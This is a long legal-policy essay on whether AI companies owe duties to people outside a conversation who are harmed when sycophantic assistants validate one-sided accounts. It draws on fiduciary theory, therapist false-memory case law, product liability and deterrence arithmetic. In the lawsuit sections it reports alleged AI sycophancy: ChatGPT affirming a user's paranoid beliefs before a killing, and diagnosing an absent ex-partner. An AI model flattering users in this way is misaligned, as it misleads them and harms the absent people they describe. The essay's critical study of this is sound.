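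### Inside or outside loyalty

We can understand such limits in two ways. Loyalty may never have entitled Dana to help with deceiving her family, in which case an assistant that refuses is still fully loyal. Or loyalty may favour helping her, but a separate duty to other people overrides it.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that developers should train an agent to be loyal to the person it acts for except when its actions would break the law. On this view, the limit on loyalty comes from outside the duty itself. Lange's account also fits this view, because he calls fiduciary duties decisive but not absolute and accepts that other moral considerations may affect how a company deploys an assistant. The Missouri comment could support either reading.

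The choice matters for Mark because a beneficiary can often release a fiduciary from part of its duty by giving informed consent. If Mark's protection were only part of what the company owed Dana, she might be able to waive it, and she would be the one entitled to complain if the company ignored it. In the case of the $4,000, she would gladly waive it and have no reason to complain. A limit outside the duty of loyalty doesn't depend on her consent or her complaint.

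The exception for illegal acts is too narrow to help the absent brother much, since telling an aunt that your brother is selfish is rarely illegal. *AI Agents and the Law* urges caution about a broader exception, because a developer that imposes its own definition of harmlessness can interfere with an agent's loyalty. In one of its examples, an agent finds an item within the user's limits and causes no apparent harm, but is still disloyal because the user didn't get the full benefit of its work. The paper also raises the possibility that a company could give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

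This is a strong objection to hidden limits and to limits that earn the company money. It is much weaker against a published rule that the assistant will not diagnose users' relatives, because Dana can know about the rule before she relies on the assistant, and the company doesn't profit from it.

### Balkin's duties to the public

*Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (Balkin, 2018) acknowledges that a fiduciary duty presupposes a contract, or something like one, between a company and its user. It can't cover a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects, because the applicant never signed up for anything. Mark is in a similar position.

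Balkin proposed a second kind of duty for such people in a 2016 lecture, which he published as an article the following year. His summary on Balkinization, *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016), takes its title from Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with built-in laws, but Balkin's laws are addressed to the people and organisations that use the machines.

Under his laws, operators of algorithms and AI agents are information fiduciaries towards their users, and businesses that are not information fiduciaries still have duties to the general public. Anyone who uses these systems must also avoid becoming an "algorithmic nuisance", which means using computing power in a way that makes other people bear the harm from one's activities. This last duty applies to fiduciaries too, so a company could owe loyalty to Dana and a public duty that extends to Mark.

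In common law, a nuisance is an interference with someone's use of their land that stops short of trespass, such as smoke from a factory. An owner can run the factory carefully and still create a nuisance by producing too much smoke. Balkin sees the same pattern in algorithms that judge people. A scoring model may be a reasonable choice for each business that uses it. But because it makes judging people easier, businesses make more judgements and reuse one another's, until someone labelled "risky" in one application is treated as risky in the next. He compares this to many small amounts of pollutant in a river that everyone uses, and wants companies to bear the burdens they have shifted onto others.

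The idea of nuisance fits sycophancy very well in one respect. A friend who agrees that Mark is impossible has given one opinion about one man, and may know him well enough to have doubts. An assistant can easily give opinions about millions of absent relatives. A court hearing a negligence claim would examine one reply at a time and might find little wrong with any of them, whereas nuisance puts the focus on their combined effect.

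Algorithmic nuisance fits this case poorly in other ways. Balkin was thinking of businesses that decide who gets a job or a loan, but the AI company decides nothing about Mark. Dana chooses to take the assistant's opinion to the family. Smoke is also easier to measure than damage to a man's standing with his aunt, although the two-sided tests could measure how often an assistant favours the narrator. Balkin argues that the First Amendment allows regulation of algorithmic nuisance because the rules would target discrimination and manipulation, but a rule about what an assistant may say about someone's brother comes much closer to regulating speech.

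The state normally brings the case when a nuisance affects the public at large, so Mark would not have to discover the conversation first.

### Alignment as fair treatment of claims

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Geoff Keeling go further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), because they give affected people a claim from the start. They argue that the right principles for an AI system are those that come out of a fair process among people with different values. They reject both the idea that the system should simply follow human intentions and the popular formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, neither gives enough guidance to a system that deals with several parties or takes seriously the need to justify the system's actions to the people it affects.

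Their account has four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Alignment can fail when one of them gains by making another worse off. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an earlier report that Gabriel led, describes how a user may gain in this way if an assistant helps them dominate others or shifts harm onto others. Dana's message about the $4,000 would be a small case of this. The report also describes the reverse, where society gains and the user is worse off, so an assistant that refused to help a frightened woman out of fairness to her brother would be misaligned too.

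Mark counts as part of "society" in this scheme, which could leave him with little protection. The public as a whole might be happy with assistants that write persuasive messages, even if a few people like him are wronged. The demand for justification protects him better, because it can be made on behalf of each person affected. He could reasonably object to a principle under which assistants present a user's suspicions as facts. He would have a much weaker objection to one under which they help his sister ask for a larger say in their mother's care. Dana could object to any principle that made assistants doubt every report of danger.

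A fair process might even reach these principles through self-interest, since most people who confide in an assistant about someone are also described by someone else. Suppose a one-sided message benefits the user by 10 points and harms the absent person by 30. If everyone were in each position equally often, everyone would end up worse off, and users choosing a policy in advance would vote against such messages. By this argument, loyalty to users as a group would require fairness to absent people.

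The argument has two weaknesses. First, people are not in each position equally often. Some confide in an assistant every day, while others never use one and appear only in what other people tell it. Second, fiduciary duties are owed to particular people. Lange analyses each user's relationship with the developer separately and leaves conflicts between users to later work. Once Dana is in a quarrel, she can say that a policy that is good for users on average is bad for her today.

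A company acting alone might also lose users to a more flattering competitor. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* separates the problem of making an AI system pursue its operator's goals from the problem of its effects on everyone else. Better engineering can solve much of the first problem, but the second usually needs outside intervention because the operator's goals are part of the cause.

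### An adviser who weighs everyone's interests

There is a serious case against giving Mark's interests any weight. Dana went to the assistant for help, and if it balances her interests against her brother's, it is acting as an arbitrator, which she never agreed to. She may then withhold facts that could count against her, which would make its advice worse. Its maker also becomes harder to hold to account, because a company whose assistant serves everyone's interests can defend almost any reply as good for somebody. Mark is also an adult who can speak for himself and use his own assistant.

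The last point is the weakest. Mark has no reason to consult anyone until he hears about the message, and a second assistant that sided with him would probably make the quarrel worse. But the other points are persuasive against an assistant that adds up both siblings' interests and recommends whatever gives the highest total. Suppose Dana wants their mother to move to a flat near her. The move is worth 10 points to Dana and minus 12 to Mark, because he would see their mother less. An assistant that weighed them equally would hold back from helping Dana make an honest case.

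An assistant that weighs Dana's interests against Mark's could also harm Mark. If a false accusation harmed him by 30 points and benefited her by 40, the assistant would help her make it. A fixed rule against helping with misleading messages protects him better, because it applies however much she stands to gain. It also leaves her free to pursue her own advantage in every other way, as a lawyer's client can.

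Fairness doesn't require neutrality. On one philosophical account, it means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and *Fairness and close personal relationships* (Newey, 2022) argues that close relationships can create such claims. An assistant isn't a close friend, but a company that has undertaken to advise Dana has given her a claim on its effort that Mark doesn't have. Mark has a narrower claim not to be misrepresented or diagnosed.

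In the dispute over the flat, then, the assistant should help Dana write the most persuasive honest message she can. It might ask her privately how Mark would manage his visits, because he is likely to raise this and she will want an answer ready. But it doesn't have to argue his side in the message.

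## Duties owed directly to people outside the conversation

A rule against misleading messages would help Mark more if he could enforce it himself. Tort law, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract, sometimes lets people sue a therapist who harmed them without ever treating them. The therapist then has a duty to a non-client, a legal duty that a professional owes directly to someone other than the client or patient. American courts disagree about when this duty exists, and most of their decisions concern parents who say that therapy led a son or daughter to accuse them falsely.

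### Threats of violence

The best-known duty to a non-client comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tarasoff. Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that when a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the threatened victim. Later rulings widely followed the decision, according to Psychiatric Times.

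Tarasoff would help Mark only if Dana threatened to hurt him, because it requires a therapist to act on a danger that comes from the patient. Part of the danger to Mark comes from what the adviser tells Dana, so the cases about false accusations are closer to his situation.

### Mower v. Baird

In March 2011 Thomas Mower's wife began taking their four-year-old daughter to a therapist, Nancy Baird, without his knowledge. According to his complaint, Baird assumed by the end of the first assessment that he had sexually abused the girl. She relied on what the mother said and on her own observation of the child. Baird called the state's child protection agency, which said the information did not yet justify a report but asked her to keep gathering information.

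Mower alleged that treatment guidelines required Baird to stop there and let a trained forensic interviewer take over. Instead she acted as both therapist and investigator until October 2012. She repeatedly asked the girl questions designed to confirm the abuse, which can lead a young child to mistake a suggestion for a memory. She did not record the early sessions. Mower first heard about the therapy in the summer of 2012, from papers in his divorce. The agency classed the abuse allegation as "supported", then changed this to "unsupported" when he challenged it, and a juvenile court found it unsubstantiated.

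He sued Baird and the centre that employed her. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that therapists owe no duty to "potential sexual abusers" when treating the alleged victim. The Utah Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Mower v. Childrens Ctr* (2018), usually called *Mower v. Baird*. Justice Himonas wrote that the law "isn't good-for-nothing" when a therapist causes a child to accuse a parent falsely. Because the case was at an early stage, the court had to assume that Mower's account was true. It decided only that he could bring the claim, and sent the case back to the trial court.

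Utah courts use five factors to decide whether a duty exists. Two can create a duty: whether the defendant acted or merely failed to act, and what legal relationship the two sides had. The other three can remove it: whether injury was foreseeable, who could best have prevented it, and other public policy concerns. A court applies these factors to a class of cases, such as those involving therapists who treat children for possible abuse by a parent, and only later considers the details of what a particular therapist did.

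The first factor, whether the defendant acted or merely failed to act, mattered most. People usually have a duty to take care that their actions don't harm others, even strangers, but they have a duty to help only those with whom they have a special relationship. Himonas treated improper therapy as an act, so Mower did not need to be Baird's patient to be owed a duty. The court did not require therapists to verify every accusation or to protect parents from accusations in general.

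None of the other three factors removed the duty. Injury was foreseeable, since someone might attack a supposed child abuser. Himonas reasoned that a parent who really did abuse the child was best placed to prevent the harm, by not committing the abuse, but that if the accusation came from the therapist's methods, only the therapist controlled them.

The court did narrow the duty, because treating abused children is valuable and assessing very young ones is difficult. A therapist is liable to a parent only for recklessly giving rise to false memories or accusations, not for ordinary carelessness. Utah's legislature had already enacted a similar limit in the Utah Code's *Nonpatient plaintiffs* section, which requires anyone suing a health care provider over someone else's treatment to prove "a knowing and reckless indifference" to the injury. The section came too late to apply to Mower, but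 the court took it as a sign of how legislators had weighed the same interests.

### The replies to Baird's side

Baird's side argued that the threat of lawsuits would discourage therapists from treating abused children. Himonas answered that the duty adds no new burden, because therapists already owe their patients competent treatment. A therapist who meets that standard would not be liable to the parent, and the recklessness limit further protects therapists who make honest mistakes.

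They also argued that a therapist would have to put the parent's interests above the child's. Himonas replied that the two have the same interest when the accusation is false, since a false memory of abuse harms the child too. The parent has to prove the accusation false to recover damages, so a therapist could never be liable for believing a child who was telling the truth.

On confidentiality, the court pointed out that judges can issue protective orders to keep sensitive records from becoming public. It said that if the privacy rules worked badly in such cases, they should be adjusted. This is the least satisfying of the three replies, because a protective order limits who sees the records but does not help a therapist whose patient refuses to let anyone use them in court.

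Mower also had to show that he could recover for the kind of harm he suffered. Courts generally do not compensate people for emotional harm caused by carelessness alone. Himonas made an exception for activities that necessarily involve the other person's emotional well-being and are especially likely to cause severe distress if done badly. Even then, the distress must appear as severe mental or physical symptoms. A parent cannot claim for the loss of a child's companionship.

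*Rocio Smith v. Kayelyn Robinson* (Himonas, 2018), a companion case decided the same day, involved a therapist who treated two children after their father and stepmother accused their mother of sexually abusing them. The mother alleged that the therapist had improperly relied on the accusers' account and worked with them against her, causing her to lose visits with her children for several years. The court held that the new duty covered the therapist's treatment of the children but not her testimony in the custody case. Of all these cases, this one is closest to the situation of an assistant that hears only Dana, because the therapist's alleged mistake was accepting one side of a family dispute.

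### Michigan and New Hampshire

The patient in Mower's case was a small child. Courts in Michigan and New Hampshire had already recognised similar duties where the patient was a teenager or an adult.

In *Lale Roberts v Kathryn Salmi LPC* (Kelly, 2014), the patient was 17 when counselling began. Her parents alleged that the counsellor, Salmi, used hypnosis and other techniques for recovering lost memories, and that their daughter then "remembered" years of abuse by her father. Investigators brought no charges. Salmi denied practising recovered memory therapy or intentionally using suggestive techniques. Michigan's Court of Appeals held that a therapist must take reasonable care not to give a patient false memories of childhood sexual abuse by a parent. Ordinary negligence is enough to breach this duty, so it is wider than Utah's in this respect.

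Kelly limited the duty in another way that matters for Dana. The duty does not apply when a patient reports abuse without having undergone techniques that could produce a false memory. Nor is a mistaken diagnosis of past abuse enough, because it is not by itself an accusation against anyone. Parents must show that the therapist's improper methods caused the false memory and that the false memory caused their losses.

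The judges split two to one. Michigan Public's *Michigan Supreme Court will look at false memories case* (2015) reported that the Michigan Supreme Court had agreed to review the case. Telios Law's *Recovered Memory Therapy is Dangerous for Therapists as Well as Patients* cites a May 2016 order from that court and still treats the appeal ruling as a warning to Michigan therapists. Utah's court relied heavily on the appeal ruling two years later.

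The New Hampshire case, *Joel Hungerford v. Susan L. Jones* (Broderick, 1998), involved a woman in her mid-twenties who had no memory of abuse when she began seeing Jones, a social worker. Jones's only training in recovering memories was a lecture at a weekend symposium. According to the complaint filed by Hungerford, the woman's father, Jones put her into a trance and led her to "recall" five assaults by him, the last of them two nights before her wedding. Jones then went to the police to vouch for the memories and encourage a prosecution. A grand jury indicted Hungerford, but the courts refused to admit the memories as evidence because they were not scientifically reliable.

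New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that the therapist, Jones, could owe the accused man a duty only because the accusation had become public. The duty arises when the therapist publicises the accusation or when the patient does so with the therapist's encouragement. The therapist breaches it if the mistake results from methods the profession does not generally accept or from the therapist's lack of qualifications. In most other circumstances, Broderick wrote, therapists should have wide freedom to look for signs of abuse without fear of being sued by the accused.

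### The courts that refused

Michigan's court surveyed the law in 2014 and listed decisions from eight states that had refused, for serious reasons, to recognise such a duty, and from four that had accepted one.

The Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Doe v. McKay* (1998) is the hardest to reconcile with the cases above, because it also involved memories that an adult had allegedly recovered in therapy. A father said that a psychologist had convinced his daughter that he abused her when she was about 11. The psychologist brought him into a session where his daughter accused him, and the psychologist told him that he had repressed his own memories of it. He alleged that the session was meant to shock him into confessing. The court still held that a therapist owes a duty of care only to the patient.

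The court gave two main reasons. First, if anyone hurt by a patient's decisions could sue the therapist, the therapist would start choosing treatments with those people in mind. The second reason was confidentiality, a problem that Utah's answer leaves out. The daughter was not suing and refused to let the psychologist disclose what she had said in therapy, so the psychologist could neither confirm nor deny the father's central claims. The daughter's only alternative was to expose her private sessions to defend a therapist she presumably valued. The father had also seen a therapist at the same practice and claimed to have been a patient himself. The court left those claims pending.

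The parents in the Pennsylvania case had weaker facts. According to *Althaus et al. v. Cohen, M.D. et al* (Castille, 2000), a 15-year-old girl had accused her father before she met her psychiatrist, Judith Cohen, and the police already knew. Over 16 months of treatment, the girl's stories grew to include strangers, ritual torture and the murder of babies. Cohen eventually testified that the girl could not distinguish fact from fantasy, and prosecutors dropped the charges against both parents. A jury awarded the girl more than $58,000 and her parents more than $213,000.

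In *Althaus et al. v. Cohen, M.D. et al*, the state's Supreme Court overturned the parents' award but left the girl's in place. Castille reasoned that Cohen had not created the harm, because it had happened before she became involved. The court had previously required therapists to warn people of specific and immediate threats, but he distinguished that duty from a duty to repair harm already done. He also feared that victims might avoid treatment if they could not count on confidentiality, and that therapists might avoid treating them. Chief Justice Flaherty dissented and would have found a duty.

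The Colorado Supreme Court's *Ryder v. Mitchell* (2002) concerned a milder accusation. A divorced mother took her two children to a psychologist, Gloria Ryder, because she believed their father was abusing them. Ryder found no evidence of abuse and concluded that the mother was turning the children against him. Ryder wrote this in a letter to the mother and sent copies to the father and the children's new therapist. The father then asked unsuccessfully for custody, and the mother sued Ryder for the trouble of responding to his request.

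The Colorado Supreme Court found no duty to the mother. It accepted that a bad opinion about someone's parenting can do real harm, but considered this much less serious than an accusation of sexual abuse, which can lead to prosecution. A therapist must also be able to tell parents how they are making a child's problems worse. The children could have sued Ryder themselves if she had been careless, which gave her a reason to be careful.

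This case shows a risk in creating a duty to protect people like Mark. Ryder had refused to endorse the mother's story about an absent man, and the mother sued her. A broad duty to everyone affected by a therapist's opinion would have let the mother punish Ryder for that refusal. An assistant that suggested Dana might be treating her brother unfairly could face the same kind of complaint, and its maker might conclude that agreeing with users was safer.

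### What divides the courts

| State | Patient | Alleged source of the accusation | Duty to the accused parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (2018) | Girl aged four | Mother's account and the therapist's questioning | Yes, not to cause it recklessly |
| Michigan (2014) | Girl aged 17 | Therapist's memory techniques | Yes, to use reasonable care |
| New Hampshire (1998) | Woman in her twenties | Therapist's memory techniques | Yes, if therapist or patient makes it public |
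| Illinois (1998) | Woman in her twenties | Therapist's memory techniques | No |
| Pennsylvania (2000) | Girl aged 15 | Patient, before treatment | No |
| Colorado (2002) | Children aged five and three | Therapist's opinion of the mother's parenting | No |

The courts' decisions differ partly because of who created the belief. Castille noted that the courts that recognised a duty had done so in false-memory cases, and the Pennsylvania case was not one. But this doesn't explain why Illinois refused to recognise a duty in a false-memory case.

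The courts disagree more deeply about when to judge the therapist. Utah's court started from the point at which a parent has proved the accusation false, when it is clear that the child and the parent wanted the same thing. The Illinois court considered the therapist during treatment, who doesn't yet know whether the abuse happened and, if it did, would be choosing between two people with opposed interests. A California court quoted in the Michigan decision made the same point, warning that therapists afraid of being wrong would practice "defensive" therapy.

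Both views are partly right. Requiring proof that an accusation was false keeps a therapist from losing a case over a true one, but the therapist may still have to defend the lawsuit. Utah's recklessness standard seems the best compromise, because a therapist can know at the time whether the profession has rejected a method, even without knowing whether the patient's story is true.

### Applying the five factors to Dana's assistant

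Suppose Dana tells the assistant that her brother Mark shouts at her, controls their mother's diary and once grabbed her arm. She asks what to call this. The assistant replies that Mark is abusive and drafts a message to the family saying so. But suppose her account is badly misleading, and Mark grabbed her arm to stop her falling.

The first factor favours Mark because the assistant acted, rather than merely failing to correct Dana. It supplied a word she had not used and wrote the message. It makes little difference that Dana pressed send. Kelly dealt with a similar point by citing a man who handed a loaded gun to his mentally unstable son. The father had acted, even though the son would fire the gun.

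If Dana had arrived already saying that Mark was abusive, the claim would be much weaker. Michigan's duty excludes patients who bring an accusation with them, and Pennsylvania's decision rested partly on the same fact. Many users probably come to an assistant because they are already angry with someone, which makes them more like this version of Dana than like the patients in the false-memory cases. An assistant can still strengthen a belief the user already holds. The parents in Michigan complained of memories that Salmi had "implanted, or reinforced", but the duty the court recognized applies only if the treatment caused the false memory.

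The second factor, the legal relationship, doesn't help Mark, because he has none with the company. Under Utah's test he may not need one if the company acted, but he is a brother, and the decisions in favour of the accused all concern parents. Utah's court emphasised the closeness of the parent-child bond and left open what it would do if the patient were an adult or the accused were not a parent. New Hampshire's decision is closer to this case on Dana's age, but the duty it recognises arises only if there was public action, meaning an effort to make the accusation common knowledge in the community. A message to five relatives probably falls short of that, though a Facebook post might be enough.

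Foreseeability, the third factor, is easier to establish for an assistant than for a single therapist. A court would ask whether any of the millions of people who describe relatives to an assistant might act violently on a false accusation. The assistant's designers could not reasonably rule this out.

The fourth factor is who could best have prevented the harm. The company controls the technique, as Baird did. It chooses what to reward in training and can test whether the assistant sides with whoever tells the story. Kelly quotes a commentator's warning that therapists using the criticised therapy validate supposed memories by "rewarding the patient with positive feedback", and an assistant trained on ratings may do something similar with a grievance. But Dana was there when Mark grabbed her arm, so she knows things the company doesn't, and she could have chosen not to send the message.

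The analogy with therapy is weakest on policy, the last factor. The assistant did not treat or examine Dana, and its maker has not promised to follow a therapist's standard of care. The Utah court could say that the duty it imposed added no burden because therapists already owed patients competent treatment. A court could not say the same of an assistant until it had decided what counts as competent advice from a machine. The rules on assessing people without examining them offer a starting point, but they bind only professionals.

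The discouraging effect could also be much larger for AI assistants than for therapists. A therapist who fears a lawsuit changes the treatment of a few patients, while a company with the same fear could change one instruction and make its assistant evasive with every user who describes violence at home. A company would have less reason to do this if the duty covered only reckless conduct, because believing a plausible account of danger is not reckless.

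Recklessness would have to mean something different for a company than for a therapist. A developer might count as reckless if it had measured how often its assistant endorsed one-sided accusations, found the rate high and released the assistant unchanged. But this standard could reward developers for never measuring. A court could avoid that by also treating a failure to run well-known tests as reckless, although it might have trouble determining which tests were well known at the time of release.

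Even with a duty in place, Mark would struggle to prove causation. Cheng and colleagues found no apology or admission of fault in 25% of the messages people wrote after a critical reply, and in 50% of those after an agreeable one. If the agreeable reply made nobody more apologetic, it accounts for half of the unapologetic messages in the second group:

(50 − 25) / 50 = 50%

The civil standard of "more likely than not" requires a probability above 50%, so Mark would narrowly fail to meet it on these figures. The true share is probably lower, because the comparison was with criticism rather than a neutral reply. A company could therefore cause thousands of extra ruptures without any one absent person being able to prove that theirs was among them. The transcript might help Mark if it showed that Dana hesitated until the assistant urged her on.

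Mark would then have to show severe distress with severe symptoms. An aunt's coldness would not be enough, and Utah excludes compensation for the loss of a family member's companionship, which may be what he minds most.

### Suits by people who were not the users

People outside the conversation have begun to sue AI companies, though for injuries much more serious than Mark's. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California that December.

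The rest of the account so far comes mostly from the estate's complaint. It alleges that over months of conversation ChatGPT affirmed Soelberg's paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was watching him and had tried to poison him, and told him he was not delusional. The estate argues that the product was defective and that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was working to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

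Like Mark, Adams was absent from the conversation. Her son, Soelberg, described her to the assistant, which allegedly agreed with him. Her estate has two advantages over Mark. Her injury was physical and fatal, and the alleged conversations are on record. OpenAI could still argue that Soelberg's illness and his own decision caused the killing.

The second suit is closer to Dana's message. In April 2026 a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a former partner who had stalked her. She alleges that he used ChatGPT to go over their break-up, that it described her as manipulative and unstable, and that he sent clinical-looking psychological reports it had produced about her to her family, friends and employer. She also says that she warned OpenAI about him and that it did too little. If her account is accurate, an assistant diagnosed someone based only on a hostile ex-partner's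 account.

Her claim over the reports is stronger under Utah's first factor because it concerns something the product allegedly did. Her claim over the ignored warnings concerns a failure to act, so it requires a special relationship like the one in Tarasoff. The warnings may still help her, since a company that knows about a particular victim can't easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

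Families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have also sued OpenAI. The company has acknowledged that it banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. This resembles Tarasoff much more than Mower, because the main complaint is that the company knew of a danger and didn't report it. But a therapist would know the patient, while a company sees a great many flagged accounts, most of them belonging to people who will never hurt anyone. A duty to report every flagged account would mean reporting many people to the police over dark jokes and fiction.

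None of these cases appears to have reached a final judgment, so courts have not decided whether an AI company owes a duty to someone its user harms.

### Why defamation law seldom helps

Courts that refuse to recognise a duty to the accused sometimes point them towards other claims. Castille mentioned that defamation, which protects reputation, might be available for conduct beyond diagnosis and treatment. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them to somebody else, and was at least careless about whether it was true.

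A private chat can meet the requirement that a statement reach someone other than its subject, since the assistant was talking to Dana about Mark. But the reply probably did little to lower her opinion of him, because she already thought badly of him and had supplied the facts. "Your brother is abusive" also looks like an opinion about facts that she can judge for herself, and the law usually protects such opinions. Mark could more easily challenge a claim that he had a diagnosed disorder, or a conviction he does not have.

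*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows how hard it can be to win a claim even over an invented fact. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked and published nothing. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any loss. Unlike the journalist, Dana may well believe the assistant, but her relatives would read her message, not the assistant's reply.

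Mark's most straightforward claim is therefore against his sister, who chose to send the message and would be liable for false statements in it. However, the law often excuses honest mistakes in communications between people with a common interest, such as a family arranging a parent's care. Suing her would also end whatever remained of their relationship.

A court might not let Mark avoid these obstacles by calling his claim negligence. Himonas quotes a warning from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, that liability for emotional harm should not "dilute or modify the requirements" of claims such as defamation. Mower's claim went ahead despite the warning, but it concerned a therapist's misconduct, while Mark's is mainly about what somebody said.

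### Treating the chatbot as a product

A rival approach treats a chatbot as a manufactured product, like a car, instead of comparing it to a therapist. Adams's estate relies partly on this theory. The People-First Chatbot Bill would classify chatbots as products for liability purposes, and a version of it was introduced in Congress in 2026.

Product liability law is well suited to claims about sycophancy. A court examines the design that every user receives, so it does not have to find a professional relationship or decide whether one reply was reasonable. A claimant can often succeed by showing that a safer design was feasible and would have prevented the injury. Anthropic's success in making Claude's relationship advice less sycophantic would be useful evidence of feasibility. The claimant could also sue the developer directly, even if another company offered the assistant to the public.

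Bystanders can generally sue too. California's Supreme Court extended strict product liability to them in 1969, in a case about a car that swerved into another. Kelly's opinion cites a Michigan decision that the makers and sellers of a slingshot owe a duty of care to a bystander whom a user injures with it. By the same reasoning, Adams did not have to be a ChatGPT user to sue.

Calling a chatbot a product in a statute would not by itself guarantee this. If the statute otherwise left ordinary product law in place, an injured bystander could normally rely on these precedents. If it created a new right to sue only for users, or for the parents of young users, people like Adams and Jane Doe would have to rely on existing law. The most important provisions for people outside the conversation are therefore those that define who may sue and for what kind of injury.

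The greater problem for Mark is the kind of injury. Product law developed to compensate people for physical injury and damaged property, and it usually offers little for distress or a lost reputation alone. In a footnote in Mower's case, Himonas distinguished an earlier decision about a medical product, reasoning that a manufacturer's relationship with a user does not generally involve the user's emotional well-being. If that is true of users, it is even harder for a bystander to claim such a relationship.

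A claimant may therefore have to choose between treating an assistant as a product and treating it as something like a therapist. Product law gives bystanders a well-established way to sue, mostly for physical injuries. Treating the assistant like a therapist might allow claims for severe distress, but only in the states that recognise a duty to people who are not patients, and perhaps only for parents. A legislature could combine the two approaches by allowing claims from anyone foreseeably injured by a chatbot's design and defining injury to include serious harm to reputation or family life. It would then need some limit, such as Utah's recklessness standard, to stop everyone in a family dispute from suing over the other side's chatbot.

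## Whether enforcement can outweigh the gain from validation

A duty to Dana or to Mark changes what a company does only if someone is likely to notice a breach and the sanction costs more than the breach earned. Both conditions are hard to meet when the breach is telling a user what she wants to hear.

### Who would complain

Suppose the assistant has agreed that Mark is a narcissist, and Dana has sent her message to the family and is pleased with the help. Mark doesn't know the conversation took place. A supervisor in a clinic might have read the notes, but no colleague or supervisor sees what the assistant wrote.

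Complaints about therapists often come from people other than the client. The UK Council for Psychotherapy keeps a register of more than 9,000 therapists, and its *Handling complaints about therapists* covers 106 complaints from 2025. Clients made only 40 of them, third parties such as employers and other regulators made 53, and therapists declared the other 13 themselves.

HCPC's *Fitness to Practise Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), which covers psychologists and 14 other British health professions, gives similar figures. Of the concerns whose source the regulator knew, patients raised 192 and the public 219, while employers, fellow professionals and professionals reporting themselves raised 629. The source of another 1,222 is unknown, and most of those did not get past the first check.

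California also receives reports from health facilities about the therapists who work for them, so a case can reach the regulator without the client having to do anything. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Statistical Report on 805 Reports* lists a 2025 case in which a county service dismissed an associate social worker and told the board, which closed the case for lack of evidence.

People in Mark's position can struggle to get a complaint investigated even when the adviser is human. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Consumer Complaints* page warns that the board may be unable to pursue a complaint from anyone but the client, because the client has a right to confidential records. The California Board of Psychology's *Complaint Fact Sheet Questions* says that board also cannot investigate a complaint about treatment without a signed release. If Mark learned that his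 sister Dana's therapist had called him a narcissist, he would probably need her help to get the therapist investigated. A parent assessed by a psychologist for a custody case is much better off, because the parent knows about the assessment and can usually read the report.

Clients also don't seem to complain that their therapists agree with them too much. UKCP sorted 35 of its complaints by cause and found 16 cases of poor communication and 12 of broken professional boundaries. None of its 11 categories covers therapists who accept a client's story too readily.

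Most complaints also end without a formal sanction. *Enforcement Report* (Beaver, Hall and Castleberry, 2025) gives figures for one quarter at the California board that oversees family therapists and clinical social workers. The board received 795 complaints, referred four cases to the Attorney General's office and issued five citations. Some of those actions probably arose from earlier complaints, so nine in 795 is only a rough estimate of the chance that a complaint leads to either one.

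### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a duty when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that someone detects a breach and a sanction follows, F is the size of the sanction, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose an assistant breaches its duty to each user once a year by endorsing a one-sided accusation, and the resulting loyalty is worth $5 per user. If the penalty is $10,000 per violation, p must exceed 5/10,000, or 1 in 2,000. With ten million users, the company gains $50 million a year, and a regulator would have to prove more than 5,000 separate violations annually for the penalties to exceed that gain. If a board took nine actions a quarter, as California's did, and all of them were against this company, the penalties would total $360,000 a year.

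The $5 gain is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. It could even be negative if flattery drives away more customers than it keeps. The table applies the same $5 to real penalties, using the largest in each of four state laws on AI therapy. It also includes California's law on companion chatbots, which lets users claim at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* (2026).

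| State law | Amount per violation | Who can act | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Up to $15,000 | State | 1 in 3,000 |
| Illinois | Up to $10,000 | State | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tennessee | $5,000 | State or private individuals | 1 in 1,000 |
| Utah | Up to $2,500 | State | 1 in 500 |
| California (companion chatbots) | At least $1,000 | Users | 1 in 200 |

Even these thresholds make the statutes look stronger than they are, because none of the statutes clearly forbids a general-purpose assistant from agreeing with Dana about her brother. For that conduct, p is close to zero, however large the penalty is.

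Mistakes by the enforcer weaken deterrence too. If a company that behaves well is still punished with probability q, then good behaviour only lowers the risk from p to q, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > G

Suppose a regulator penalises 1 in 1,000 one-sided replies but also 1 in 1,500 fair ones, because it often can't tell them apart. A $10,000 penalty then costs the company an average of $10 per one-sided reply and about $6.67 per fair one. Being fair saves it only about $3.33 per reply, which is less than the $5 it gains from being one-sided. This is a serious problem for family quarrels, where the regulator may never find out what happened between the siblings.

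### Fines, lawsuits and closure

Per-violation fines work well for publicly visible conduct, such as advertising an "AI therapist", but poorly for private conversations, because someone has to find each violation.

An attorney general can instead sue over a design that affects every user. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and keeps adding safeguards.

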